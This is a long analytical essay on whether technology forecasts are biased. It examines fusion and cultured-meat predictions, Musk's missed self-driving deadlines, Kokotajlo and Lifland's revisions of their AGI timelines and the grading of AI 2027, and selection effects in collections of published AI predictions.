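The figures in the table match points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to the statements about demonstration plants, although they look like averages for each decade. Only one of those statements dates from before 2000. It comes from a 1989 report and is in the past tense: fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". The early optimism in the table therefore depends heavily on a single remark. Other writers at the time were discussing commercial plants, and most put them 30 to 50 years away.

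Straight lines fitted to the same data suggest that the expected wait shrank by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and by 4.3 for a commercial one. Neither trend is statistically significant. Even if both trends are real, the predicted dates moved later by 7.5 and 5.7 years per decade, respectively. They would have moved by ten if fusion had always stayed the same number of years away, as the joke has it. An unbiased forecast also moves later as time passes without a plant being built, so neither figure is enough to establish bias.

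About a dozen of the 45 publications only repeated the joke that fusion is "always 50 years away". Takeda and colleagues counted these as forecasts, reasoning that an author who quotes the joke probably shares the sentiment. They recorded a 50-year forecast even for a book that set out to dispel the notion. Using these data to test the joke is therefore partly circular.

The review also isn't a revision history, because different people made the statements, and private companies joined in towards the end. In 2022 most fusion companies thought that no plant would power a grid before the 2030s, while researchers on public projects often named the 2040s or 2050s. So the average predicted wait could fall between 2012 and 2022 without anyone changing their mind. Some of the early dates have passed, including a 2025 target for a demonstration plant from a 2005 article, which provides some direct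 evidence of optimism. However, the forecasts all concern a single event that hasn't happened yet.

### Money that never came

Fusion researchers often say they missed their forecast dates because governments never funded the programme they had planned. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan in which the date of a demonstration reactor depended on which of several levels of funding the programme received. At the lowest level, one might never be built. By the 1980s budgets had fallen towards that level. The early dates were conditional on money that didn't arrive, so we can't use them to judge whether the planners understood the engineering.

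The military sometimes said that it had "stretched out" a late programme for lack of funds. Marshall and Meckling accept this explanation only if spending was below the original plan. If a programme received all the funding requested and still ran out, its costs had been underestimated, and the delay counts as forecast error. They found that real stretch-outs were infrequent, and that none of their ten late systems had been stretched out in this sense.

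A forecast with a justified condition can still leave readers expecting too early a date. Suppose a physicist expects a plant in 20 years with full funding and in 50 years without it, and gives full funding a 30% chance. Her mean wait is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 50, or 41 years. If she publishes "20 years, given full funding" and newspapers drop the last three words, the public record will show an optimistic forecast she never made. But if she has watched governments refuse full funding for two decades and still emphasizes the 20-year estimate, she is at least encouraging the mistake. She could prevent it by publishing both estimates and the 30% chance.

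### Counts across many technologies

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which covers many fields, found that forecasters overestimated the time to an event about as often as they underestimated it. This is the best evidence against general optimism about technology. But counts of early and late arrivals tend to leave out events that haven't happened yet, and the forecasts of those events may include the most optimistic ones.

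In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list. The panel found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener were therefore too confident overall, but a list like theirs can only show errors of optimism. An innovation that arrived in 1975 counts as a success even if they had privately expected it in 1995, and one that they never thought of isn't counted.

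Forecasts about meat grown from animal cells have a much worse record. In 2021, Neil Dullaghan of the research group Rethink Priorities tallied 273 public predictions, many of them from companies with a product to sell. Of the 84 that had come due, 75 were wrong and nine were right. The usual error was to expect products too soon. However, forecasts with the nearest dates come due first. A 2015 prediction of cheap cultured meat for 2040 may prove too pessimistic, but nobody could have scored it in 2021.

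### Why the direction of bias depends on the class

A reference class is a set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar to a new one. She would move a new forecast later if she used weapons or cultured meat as the class, move it earlier if she used solar power, and leave it unchanged if she used the collection by Fye and colleagues. These classes disagree partly because of how people assembled the records. When a technology is unfinished, some forecasts of its completion may already have proved too early, but none can yet have proved too late. Solar power attracted so much study because the IEA had underestimated its growth so badly.

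The technologies also differ in ways that plausibly affect the errors. A new missile or fusion plant works only when every part works, including parts nobody has built before. An engineer who overlooks one of them will predict too early a date, and she is much less likely to include a difficult part that proves unnecessary. Solar panels already worked when the IEA began to underestimate them. Factories were making them in enormous numbers at falling cost, and the IEA wrongly expected this to slow down. The cargo aircraft fit the same explanation, since they used familiar parts and their forecast errors were small.

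Nuclear power fits the novelty explanation less well. Engineers had been building reactors for decades, yet the IEA's goal-based scenarios contained too much nuclear power and too little solar. Perhaps the size of each project matters more than the novelty of the technology, since reactors are huge construction projects, whereas solar panels are mass-produced. Or governments may have failed to adopt the nuclear policies that the scenarios assumed.

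With so few classes, an analyst who has seen the results can always find some feature that separates the early misses from the late ones. She would learn more by choosing the feature before collecting new cases. A small reactor built on a production line would be a good test case because it resembles the missiles in novelty and the solar panels in manufacture, so the two explanations imply corrections of opposite sign.

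## Individual forecasters on self-driving cars and AGI

An individual's record avoids a problem with the average expected wait for fusion, which can fall simply because new people join the debate. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been giving dates for self-driving cars since 2013, and most of them have passed. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published a series of median dates for AGI, all of which are still in the future.

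### Eleven deadlines for one event

Musk has predicted demonstrations, software releases and taxi fleets, among other things. The table covers only his predictions of when Tesla's customers will be able to let their own cars drive them unsupervised, at least in some places. It has one statement for each year from 2015 to 2025. Where Musk named only a year, the table uses the end of that year as the deadline.

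| Statement | What Musk expected | Deadline | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | Oct 2018 | 3.0 |
| Jan 2016 | Owners can summon a car from across the country | Jan 2018 | 2.0 |
| May 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel | May 2019 | 2.0 |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving "next year" | End of 2019 | 1.1 |
| Feb 2019 | Drivers can sleep until they arrive | End of 2020 | 1.9 |
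| Jul 2020 | The basics of "Level 5", full automation in all conditions | End of 2020 | 0.5 |
| Jan 2021 | The car drives more reliably than a person | End of 2021 | 1.0 |
| Apr 2022 | The car drives at least as well as a person | End of 2022 | 0.7 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | End of 2023 | 0.6 |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | 1.2 |
| Apr 2025 | Drivers can sleep in the car in many cities | End of 2025 | 0.7 |

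He missed all eleven deadlines. As of November 2026, a customer's Tesla still needs an attentive driver, even with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. A line fitted to the table has a slope of 0.82, so the predicted date moved about ten months later for every year that passed. That slope alone doesn't establish bias, because an unbiased forecaster facing a constant hazard would have a slope of 1 until the event happened.

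The misses are much stronger evidence. Seven of the waits in the table (those that began in 2015, 2018 and each year from 2020 to 2024) don't overlap, because each deadline had passed before Musk made the next of these predictions. If the dates were honest medians, the car had a 50% chance of arriving in each period, whatever had happened before, and the chance of missing all seven was (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%. If he meant that each date had an 80% chance, which better fits how confidently he usually talks, the chance of missing all seven was about 1 in 78,000. Self-driving is a single event, but he had six opportunities to learn from a missed deadline before setting the next.

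Musk had made a much better forecast earlier. In October 2014 he expected people to be able to sleep in their cars by 2023, but a year later he moved the date up to 2018. So far, the 2014 forecast has a slippage ratio of at least 1.3, and the 2015 forecast at least 3.7.

Other Tesla products also usually arrived later than he predicted. The research firm Hudson Labs (2026) checked 151 predictions he made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. Of the 47 from the first three years, 44 have a clear result, and he missed 36 of those (82%). He missed ten of the eleven about autonomy and robotaxis (driverless taxis). The exception was a limited test release of FSD, which he predicted eight days in advance.

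Most of the other products Musk promised did arrive. Using Hudson Labs' dates, the slippage ratio was 1.1 for Tesla's German factory, 1.8 for a monthly FSD subscription and 1.9 for the Cybertruck pickup. An insurance product that he promised within a month took four months, while production of the Model Y car began months before his deadline. Tesla's "Battery Day" presentation also has a short revision history. In April 2019 Musk expected it by early 2020, in July he said February or March, and in January 2020 he said April. It took place that September, which gives a slippage ratio of 1.5 for his first forecast.

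The share of deadlines missed doesn't show how large the misses were. It counts two of Musk's forecasts for 2020 equally. He expected Tesla to deliver comfortably more than 500,000 cars, and it delivered 499,550. He also expected a million robotaxis, and there were none.

### Promises, incentives and a changing product

Musk has reasons to announce an early date regardless of what he believes. Hetzner (2025, *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing*) notes that investors valued Tesla at $1.3 trillion, more than the rest of the car industry combined, and that self-driving was one of the main reasons. In 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors who accused Musk of misleading them about self-driving. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that his statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism.

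If Musk's dates were best-case targets, they reveal little about his beliefs. Suppose each was his 10th percentile, the date by which he privately saw a 10% chance of success. The chance of missing all seven would then be 0.9⁷, or 48%, so his record would be unremarkable. But he didn't present them as long shots. In February 2019 he said he was certain Tesla would be "feature complete" that year, with cars completing whole trips without an intervention. By 2024 he admitted that he tended to be a little optimistic about dates, but he kept setting them about a year ahead. A reader quoted in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* asks how many years to add when Musk says "fairly confident" and how many when he says "quite confident", which nobody can answer without probabilities.

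The public data gave little support for the later dates. In January 2025 Musk praised driver-collected figures in which the distance between critical interventions on highways had risen from 85 miles to 724. Hetzner points out that part of the jump came from comparing different kinds of software, and that in cities the distance had risen only from 21 miles to 40. Electrek's *Elon Musk is about to masterfully move the goalpost* (2025) puts the overall distance at about 500 miles, compared with the 700,000 miles human drivers go between collisions, which Tesla aims to beat. If the distance doubled every six months, roughly the rate in cities, closing that gap would take more than five years. This comparison overstates the gap, because many interventions don't prevent a collision, but Musk expected success within the year.

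The product being forecast has also changed. In June 2025 Tesla opened a taxi service in part of Austin, Texas, with about ten of its own cars and a safety monitor in the front seat of each. Electrek had warned that Musk would claim this as a victory, even though Tesla had been selling owners self-driving for their own cars since 2016. If the Austin service counts as the arrival of robotaxis, the record for his April 2020 prediction that they could operate in some markets in 2021 is complete, with a slippage ratio of 3.1. His record on self-driving in customers' own cars is still incomplete.

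In October 2026 Tesla gave a new date for those cars, the second quarter of 2027, this time through its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), the cars will drive unsupervised only as part of Tesla's taxi network and only where it already operates, in parts of six metropolitan areas. The Korean broadcaster SBS's *운전대 손 뗀다"…테슬라, 내년 2분기 '무감독 FSD' 도입* quotes him as saying that only some customers' cars will be included. In July 2025 Musk had promised unsupervised "personal use" in certain places by the end of that year, and Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) notes that Tesla has now changed the promise along with the date. Tesla has also told owners whose cars have an older computer that it can't run the unsupervised software, so some people may never get what they paid for.

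Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab gets a for sale date at last* (2026) reports that Tesla hopes to deliver its first Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel, to customers by the end of 2026. If it does, a customer will own a self-driving Tesla before the promised software reaches anyone else's car. Whether this resolves Musk's old predictions depends on whether "their own cars" means any Tesla or only the ones people had already bought, so an analyst should settle the definition soon.

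Secondhand lists of Musk's predictions also need checking. Electrek got its list from Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's AI company, and the list gives 2021 as the target year for a million robotaxis. When Musk first made the promise, in April 2019, the target was 2020.

### Kokotajlo's medians for AGI

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't have a product to deliver, and they publish their reasons for most revisions. The table takes Kokotajlo's medians from a history that the AI Futures Project compiled, and adds what each original statement was about.

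| Statement | Median | What the statement was about |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (imputed) | Parity between humans and machines |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (imputed) | High-level machine intelligence |
| Nov 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" |
| Aug 2021 | 2029 (recalled later) | His "AI timelines" |
| Dec 2022 | 2027 (recalled later) | AGI |
| Nov 2023 | 2027 | Automation of 99% of fully remote jobs |
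| Jan 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| Feb 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| Apr 2025 | 2028 | An "intelligence explosion" |
| Aug 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| Nov 2025 | Around 2030 | "Our timelines" |
| Jan 2026 | December 2030 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Each of the first two medians is extrapolated from a single probability. The December 2022 entry is also less certain than it looks, because its number comes from February 2025, when Kokotajlo mentioned that his median had been 2027 since 2022. In the statement quoted for December 2022, he wrote only that his timelines had shortened somewhat.

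The forecasts are also about different events. Humanity could pass a point of no return before AI can do every remote job, and AI could do those jobs without matching the best experts at everything. Kokotajlo's definition has probably become more demanding over the years, which would push his dates later even if he had learned nothing new. The group says he read the 2018 question as asking about something like today's definition, but it doesn't say this about the later statements.

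### Where the record starts

Testing whether Kokotajlo and Lifland tend to revise in one direction requires choosing a starting date. The table gives each man's net revision up to January 2026 in years, rounded to the nearest half. Where a forecast names only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the group does.

| Start | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| First entry (2018 and 2021) | −39.5 | −25.5 |
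| January 2024 | +3.5 | −3.5 |
| April 2025 | +2.5 | +3.5 |

Whether the two men's AGI forecasts look biased, and in which direction, depends on the starting date. Judging from their first entries onward, both seem to have expected AGI far too late and to have been correcting this ever since. Judging from April 2025, when they published *AI 2027*, both seem to have been too optimistic and to be moving their forecasts later. From January 2024, their forecasts moved by the same amount in opposite directions, in response to largely the same news. Kokotajlo's forecast changed very little in the five years from November 2020.

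The slope of predicted date on statement date is no more reliable here. Kokotajlo's slope from December 2022 to January 2026, counting his reaffirmations, is 1.1. This is steeper than Musk's 0.8, although Musk had missed every deadline in his table and Kokotajlo had missed none. Over Kokotajlo's whole record, the slope is negative.

The measured revision depends as much on when the record ends as on when it starts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than do without an Automated Coder. That is an earlier milestone than AGI, so the revision can't simply be added to the table. But by mid-August, Kokotajlo's AGI median was less than two and a half years away, according to a reader's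 comment on the group's next update. That puts it before the spring of 2029, so he had reversed most of his postponement since April 2025.

The group has since moved its dates earlier again. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagreed with its latest update and put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which implies that the group's own figure is higher. His other complaint is about slow updating rather than bias. He says many forecasters who moved their dates that month should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already described how fast they were going.

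Other forecasters also shortened their timelines during 2026. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought AGI might be five to ten years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he now expects it in 2028 or 2029. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his most likely date for AI that can fully improve itself from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). These forecasters watch the same model releases and read one another, so their agreement adds little evidence about any one forecaster's bias.

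AGI hasn't arrived under any of these definitions, so nobody can calculate a forecast error yet. If it arrives in the middle of 2029, Kokotajlo's medians of 2027 and 2028 will have been optimistic, and those of 2070, 2050 and December 2030 pessimistic. He moved his date later in his 2025 revision, which may turn out to have been a mistake.

### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 summarized the Guardian's article in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which gives the early 2030s instead of 2027 for AI that writes code autonomously, and 2034 for superintelligence. The summary also mentions that 2027 was only the "most likely" year and that other members of the team expected later ones.

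The newspapers had compared different forecasters as well as different statistics. AI Futures Project explains that its website displayed results for Lifland's assumptions by default, and reporters attributed them to Kokotajlo. Those results came from a single run of the group's model with every input at its median, which can give quite a different date from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs. They also left out the adjustments each man makes afterwards to reach his own forecast. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

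The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had drawn a similar conclusion in November 2025, writing in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. Kokotajlo had written "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which is close to an even chance of AGI this decade.

### News and rebuilt models

Lifland's record is more useful than Kokotajlo's for separating news from changes of method, because he gives a reason for nearly every revision.

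| Forecast made | Median | Revision | Lifland's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | – | Similar to another forecaster's estimate for "transformative AI" |
| Jul 2022 | 2050 | −10 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| Jan 2024 | 2038 | −12 | Probably fast progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | −3 | Partly the company he kept |
| Dec 2024 | 2032 | −3 | Early results from his group's model, and high scores on a test of AI research |
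| Apr 2025 | 2031 | −1 | Two finished versions of the model |
| Jul 2025 | 2033 | +2 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| Nov 2025 | 2035 | +2 | Early results from a rebuilt model |
| Jan 2026 | January 2035 | −0.5 | The rebuilt model, with his own adjustments |

("Downlift" presumably refers to evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down.) The early revisions were mostly responses to news, but the model has contributed to every revision since December 2024. Both postponements in 2025 came at least partly from correcting or replacing the model, so his later dates that year are weak evidence that AI itself was progressing more slowly than he had expected. The group released the rebuilt version, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025.

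Kokotajlo's postponements are harder to classify. In February 2025 he credited an argument by Lifland and a colleague, but added that he probably found it convincing because of recent events, such as slower gains from the first stage of training. In August he announced his new median after a conversation with another researcher. In November he cited news, saying that things were going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

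In 2021 Lifland tried to correct for bias by discounting the dates given by people in AI and AI safety, because he thought people who enter those fields are more likely than others to expect AGI soon. This was a sensible precaution, but the size of the discount was a guess, and he moved his own median 22 years earlier over the next three years. He doesn't say exactly when he dropped the discount. He had underestimated the benchmarks, as he says the crowd had too, and this gave him a reason to trust the people with short timelines more. By mid-2024, spending time with them was also moving his dates earlier. That could have been a second mistake, since the group was still selected in the way he had tried to correct for.

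The April 2026 revision mixes news, measurement and judgement. The model used "time horizons", a measure by the research group METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, in terms of the time it takes a person. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's new version of the measure and added three newly tested AI models. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of how quickly the horizon doubles from 5.5 months to 4. If an Automated Coder were ten doublings away, this would bring it 15 months closer. Finally, he was so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. (The group's model is more complicated, so these are only rough sizes.)

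Part of the reduction in the estimated doubling time came from further analysis of old data. An efficient forecaster would already have used that information in January, so this part of the revision is a small sign of inefficiency. It isn't a sign of optimism, because it moved the forecast date earlier.

In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two more methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. But the evidence he used to choose the starting value ranged from an uplift of at most 1.2 in a METR study to a typical answer of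 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With everything else unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and one of 4 gives September 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Because the methods share these judgements, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent methods would be.

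Lifland tries to allow for mistakes he hasn't found yet. In April 2025 his group's model gave the end of 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 because he suspected the model was missing something. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth than 2028. In August 2026 he again chose a later date than the model's, but made a smaller adjustment because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

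### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains dated predictions about computing power, company revenue, AI capabilities and other quantities, so it can be checked without waiting for AGI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each quantity's progress with the scenario and found that, overall, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update gives a range of 70% to 90%.

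If progress runs at a constant 65% of the predicted speed, everything takes 1/0.65, or 1.54, times as long, and 1.54 is the slippage ratio. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Those milestones were 21 and 33 months away. Dividing both intervals by 0.65 would move the milestones to late 2027 and mid-2029.

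| Assessment | Pace | Slippage ratio | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 100% | 1.00 | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| February 2026 | 65% | 1.54 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| August 2026, low | 70% | 1.43 | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| August 2026, high | 90% | 1.11 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

This assumes the later stages slip by the same proportion as the early ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this in February because they expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. When they allowed for slower growth, their range moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

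AI 2027 was written around a modal year, and Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028, so a pace below 100% is not a sign of bias in the authors' own forecasts. If we place the scenario's explosion in mid-2027 and his median in mid-2028, the explosion was 27 months away from April 2025 in the scenario and 39 months away in his forecast, so he expected a pace of about 69%. The February grade was slightly below that, and the August range is mostly above it. On this evidence, his April 2025 median was about right, and his later postponement may have been a mistake.

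The forecasters graded their own predictions and had a lot of freedom in how to do it. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and the median of the 15 was 84%. The forecasters preferred the category averages because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less important. This choice made their scenario look worse, which counts in their favour.

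The August range comes from a different set of predictions. The authors dropped the 2025 predictions about benchmarks and computing power, lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began, and split one prediction about this speed-up into two. Part of the rise from 65% may therefore reflect the new predictions. Their largest error was to expect the public to care much more about AI by now, and they wonder whether they picked a bad measure of this. In the comments, one author suggested that they should perhaps have left this prediction out of the calculation, because public attention doesn't affect how quickly AI improves. He is probably right, but letting forecasters decide which predictions count after seeing the results is risky.

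They judge the parts without numbers more generously. They count the prediction that people would hand work to AI agents through office chat programs as correct in spirit, though they don't think many people did. They admit that some of the successes were already true at the time of publication. They also record clear failures. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead in early 2026 was two months at most. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which had not happened by August 2026.

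Naam, an outside critic, reaches a harsher verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using new data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the scenario implied. Tests with clear right answers may overstate AI's ability at messy real work, and grades that rely on them would then be too high. But Naam's comparison covers only four months and uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail. If real research tasks continue to lag behind, the slippage ratio for automated research will be higher than the authors' grades suggest.

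## Which forecasts get published and kept

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Musk have long public records because each gave a date publicly and then kept giving new ones. Most people with an opinion about AGI have never published it. If people who expect AGI late are less likely to publish, the public record will look optimistic even if the field as a whole isn't.

Suppose that private dates for AGI follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of 15 years, and that people publish only dates before 2045. The mean published date is then

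2045 − 15 × √(2/π) ≈ 2033

The published dates also have a standard deviation of only 9 years, so forecasters seem to agree more than they do. Weaker selection has a smaller effect. If people who forecast early dates are three times as likely to publish as people who forecast late ones, the mean published date is 2039.

Selection can also push published revisions toward later dates. Suppose half of the variance in private dates comes from lasting differences of opinion and half from passing moods, and everyone's mood has changed a year later. The mean date of the people who published is then only half as far from 2045 as before, so it moves from 2033 to 2039. The people who stayed silent move their dates six years earlier on average, but they don't publish those revisions.

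Efficient forecasters would have corrected for their moods before publishing, so their next revisions would still average zero. Selecting forecasts by their first date therefore produces a trend in revisions only if the forecasts already contain avoidable errors.

We also can't tell from selection which group is right. If AGI arrives in 2033, the people who published will have been right on average, and the half who didn't will have been far too pessimistic.

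Forecasts can drop out of the record at four points: when people choose a field, when they decide whether to publish, when they decide whether to announce a revision, and when someone later compiles a list.

### Why early dates reach the record

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives five reasons to expect published forecasts to lean early. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't hold, so someone whose forecast is ordinary has little reason to publish it. This favours very late dates as well as very early ones. People who expect human-level AI within a decade are also more concerned about it than people who expect it in a century, so they talk about it more, and publishers are probably keener on their books. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, who make most of the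 public predictions.

The remaining two reasons involve "reverse predictions", which say that AI will not arrive by some date. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no machine would converse enough like a person to pass the Turing test by 2029. An early version of the best-known collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's. It also listed several predictions of "70 years" from a group whose members had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers had recorded the first answer as a prediction and ignored the others.

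This mistake makes the recorded date depend mainly on the year in the question. In the invented field, 14% of people would say yes to "AGI by 2029?", and a careless compiler would log 2029 for each. If the question were about 2060, 84% would say yes, and the compiler would log 2060. A yes gives only an upper limit on a person's date, and a no gives a lower limit. An analyst who keeps both kinds of answer can use the two percentages to recover the mean of 2045 and the standard deviation of 15 years, assuming a normal distribution.

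Even a careful compiler can miss reverse predictions. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. The recorded dates then average about 2025, although the dates all ten expect average about 2050.

### The MIRI collection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned the best-known collection of AI predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

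Armstrong and Sotala reported that 34% of 62 expert predictions and 39% of 33 non-expert ones put AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of waiting times. The researchers concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that recent predictions might well suffer from the old biases. However, as with cultured meat, the forecasts with the nearest dates come due first, so the failures were bound to include few long waits.

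They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions gave a date within five years of when the predictor could expect to die. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between people's ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument, so Kurzweil and four other people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts predict AI badly, arguing that they disagree widely and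 that many of their predictions have failed. He pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictors' actual occupations. He found that AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

AI Impacts also edited the collection, as *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. It removed duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, large surveys entered as single predictions, and some data that earlier compilers had gathered in a biased way. It also added some missing predictions, leaving 65 entries in total. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046.

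AI Impacts removed repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. This is sensible for a survey of opinion, which shouldn't count one person several times, but it deletes most of the revision histories and makes the collection much less useful for studying revisions.

### Who enters the field

For each statement in the edited collection, AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which its author implied human-level AI was more likely than not. The table gives the medians for statements made since 2000.

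| Group | Statements | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers' median forecast is 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to choose AGI research, but acknowledges that the gap could also reflect expertise, since people who work on AGI may know something that other researchers don't. Wishful thinking after they join could also contribute, and AI Impacts hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers had made their statements earlier. It treats the gap as roughly the most that selection could account for.

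The samples are small, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how the groups are compared. A later update by AI Impacts puts the difference between the two groups in 2015 at anywhere from about five years to at least sixty.

A researcher could separate selection from expertise by asking students for their forecast dates before they choose a specialism and again some years later. If future AGI researchers already gave earlier dates than other students, that would point to selection. If their dates moved earlier only after training, expertise would be more plausible, although colleagues could also have influenced them. Lifland had no such data when he chose his 2021 discount for people in AI.

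### Who publishes

Surveys should be less affected by selection than voluntary statements. People usually decide to take part in a survey before they see the questions, and most who start it answer any given question. Answering also takes little effort and is usually anonymous, so it attracts fewer people with a message to promote than writing a book does. AI Impacts therefore estimated the effect of publication by comparing surveys with statements from similar groups.

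| Survey | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

Three other surveys covered mixed groups, and their medians fell within the range of the matching statements. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that statements are early by less than a decade. In the invented field, people who predicted early dates would have to be three times as likely to publish to produce a six-year gap, and about eleven times as likely to produce a ten-year gap.

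The evidence for even this modest gap is weak. Kruel's interviews are in both datasets, so part of the comparison is between the same answers. The largest difference, for the Bainbridge survey, uses a median of 2062 for statements by "others", but that group's median since 2000 is 2101, which would make the survey 16 years earlier than the statements. However, a statement often gives a year that its author happened to be discussing, which may be later than the author's own median. Correcting for that would widen the gap.

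A 1973 poll suggests that the gap was once larger. Donald Michie asked experts in or around AI when machines would reach adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that one expert said ten years, 16 said twenty, 20 said fifty and 26 said more than fifty. By contrast, all six pre-1980 predictions in the MIRI collection gave waits shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If early predictions were like later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would be 1/2⁶, or 1.6%.

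*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* compares Michie's poll with the whole collection, most of which is much more recent. AI Impacts considers them too different for the comparison to reveal much about surveys and statements, but adds that a comparison within the same period would probably have shown a larger difference, though with very few statements. Someone who knew only the surviving statements would think AI researchers of the 1970s were far more optimistic than Michie found them to be.

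### Who announces a revision

Stock analysts are a well-documented example of forecasters who stop publishing when their opinion worsens. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, studied how analysts choose which companies to follow, using data on 523 analysts at 129 brokerages and 3,774 companies (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *The Trouble with Good News*, 1997). Analysts tended to add a company when their information was favourable and drop it when it was unfavourable, so their last report rarely contained the bad news.

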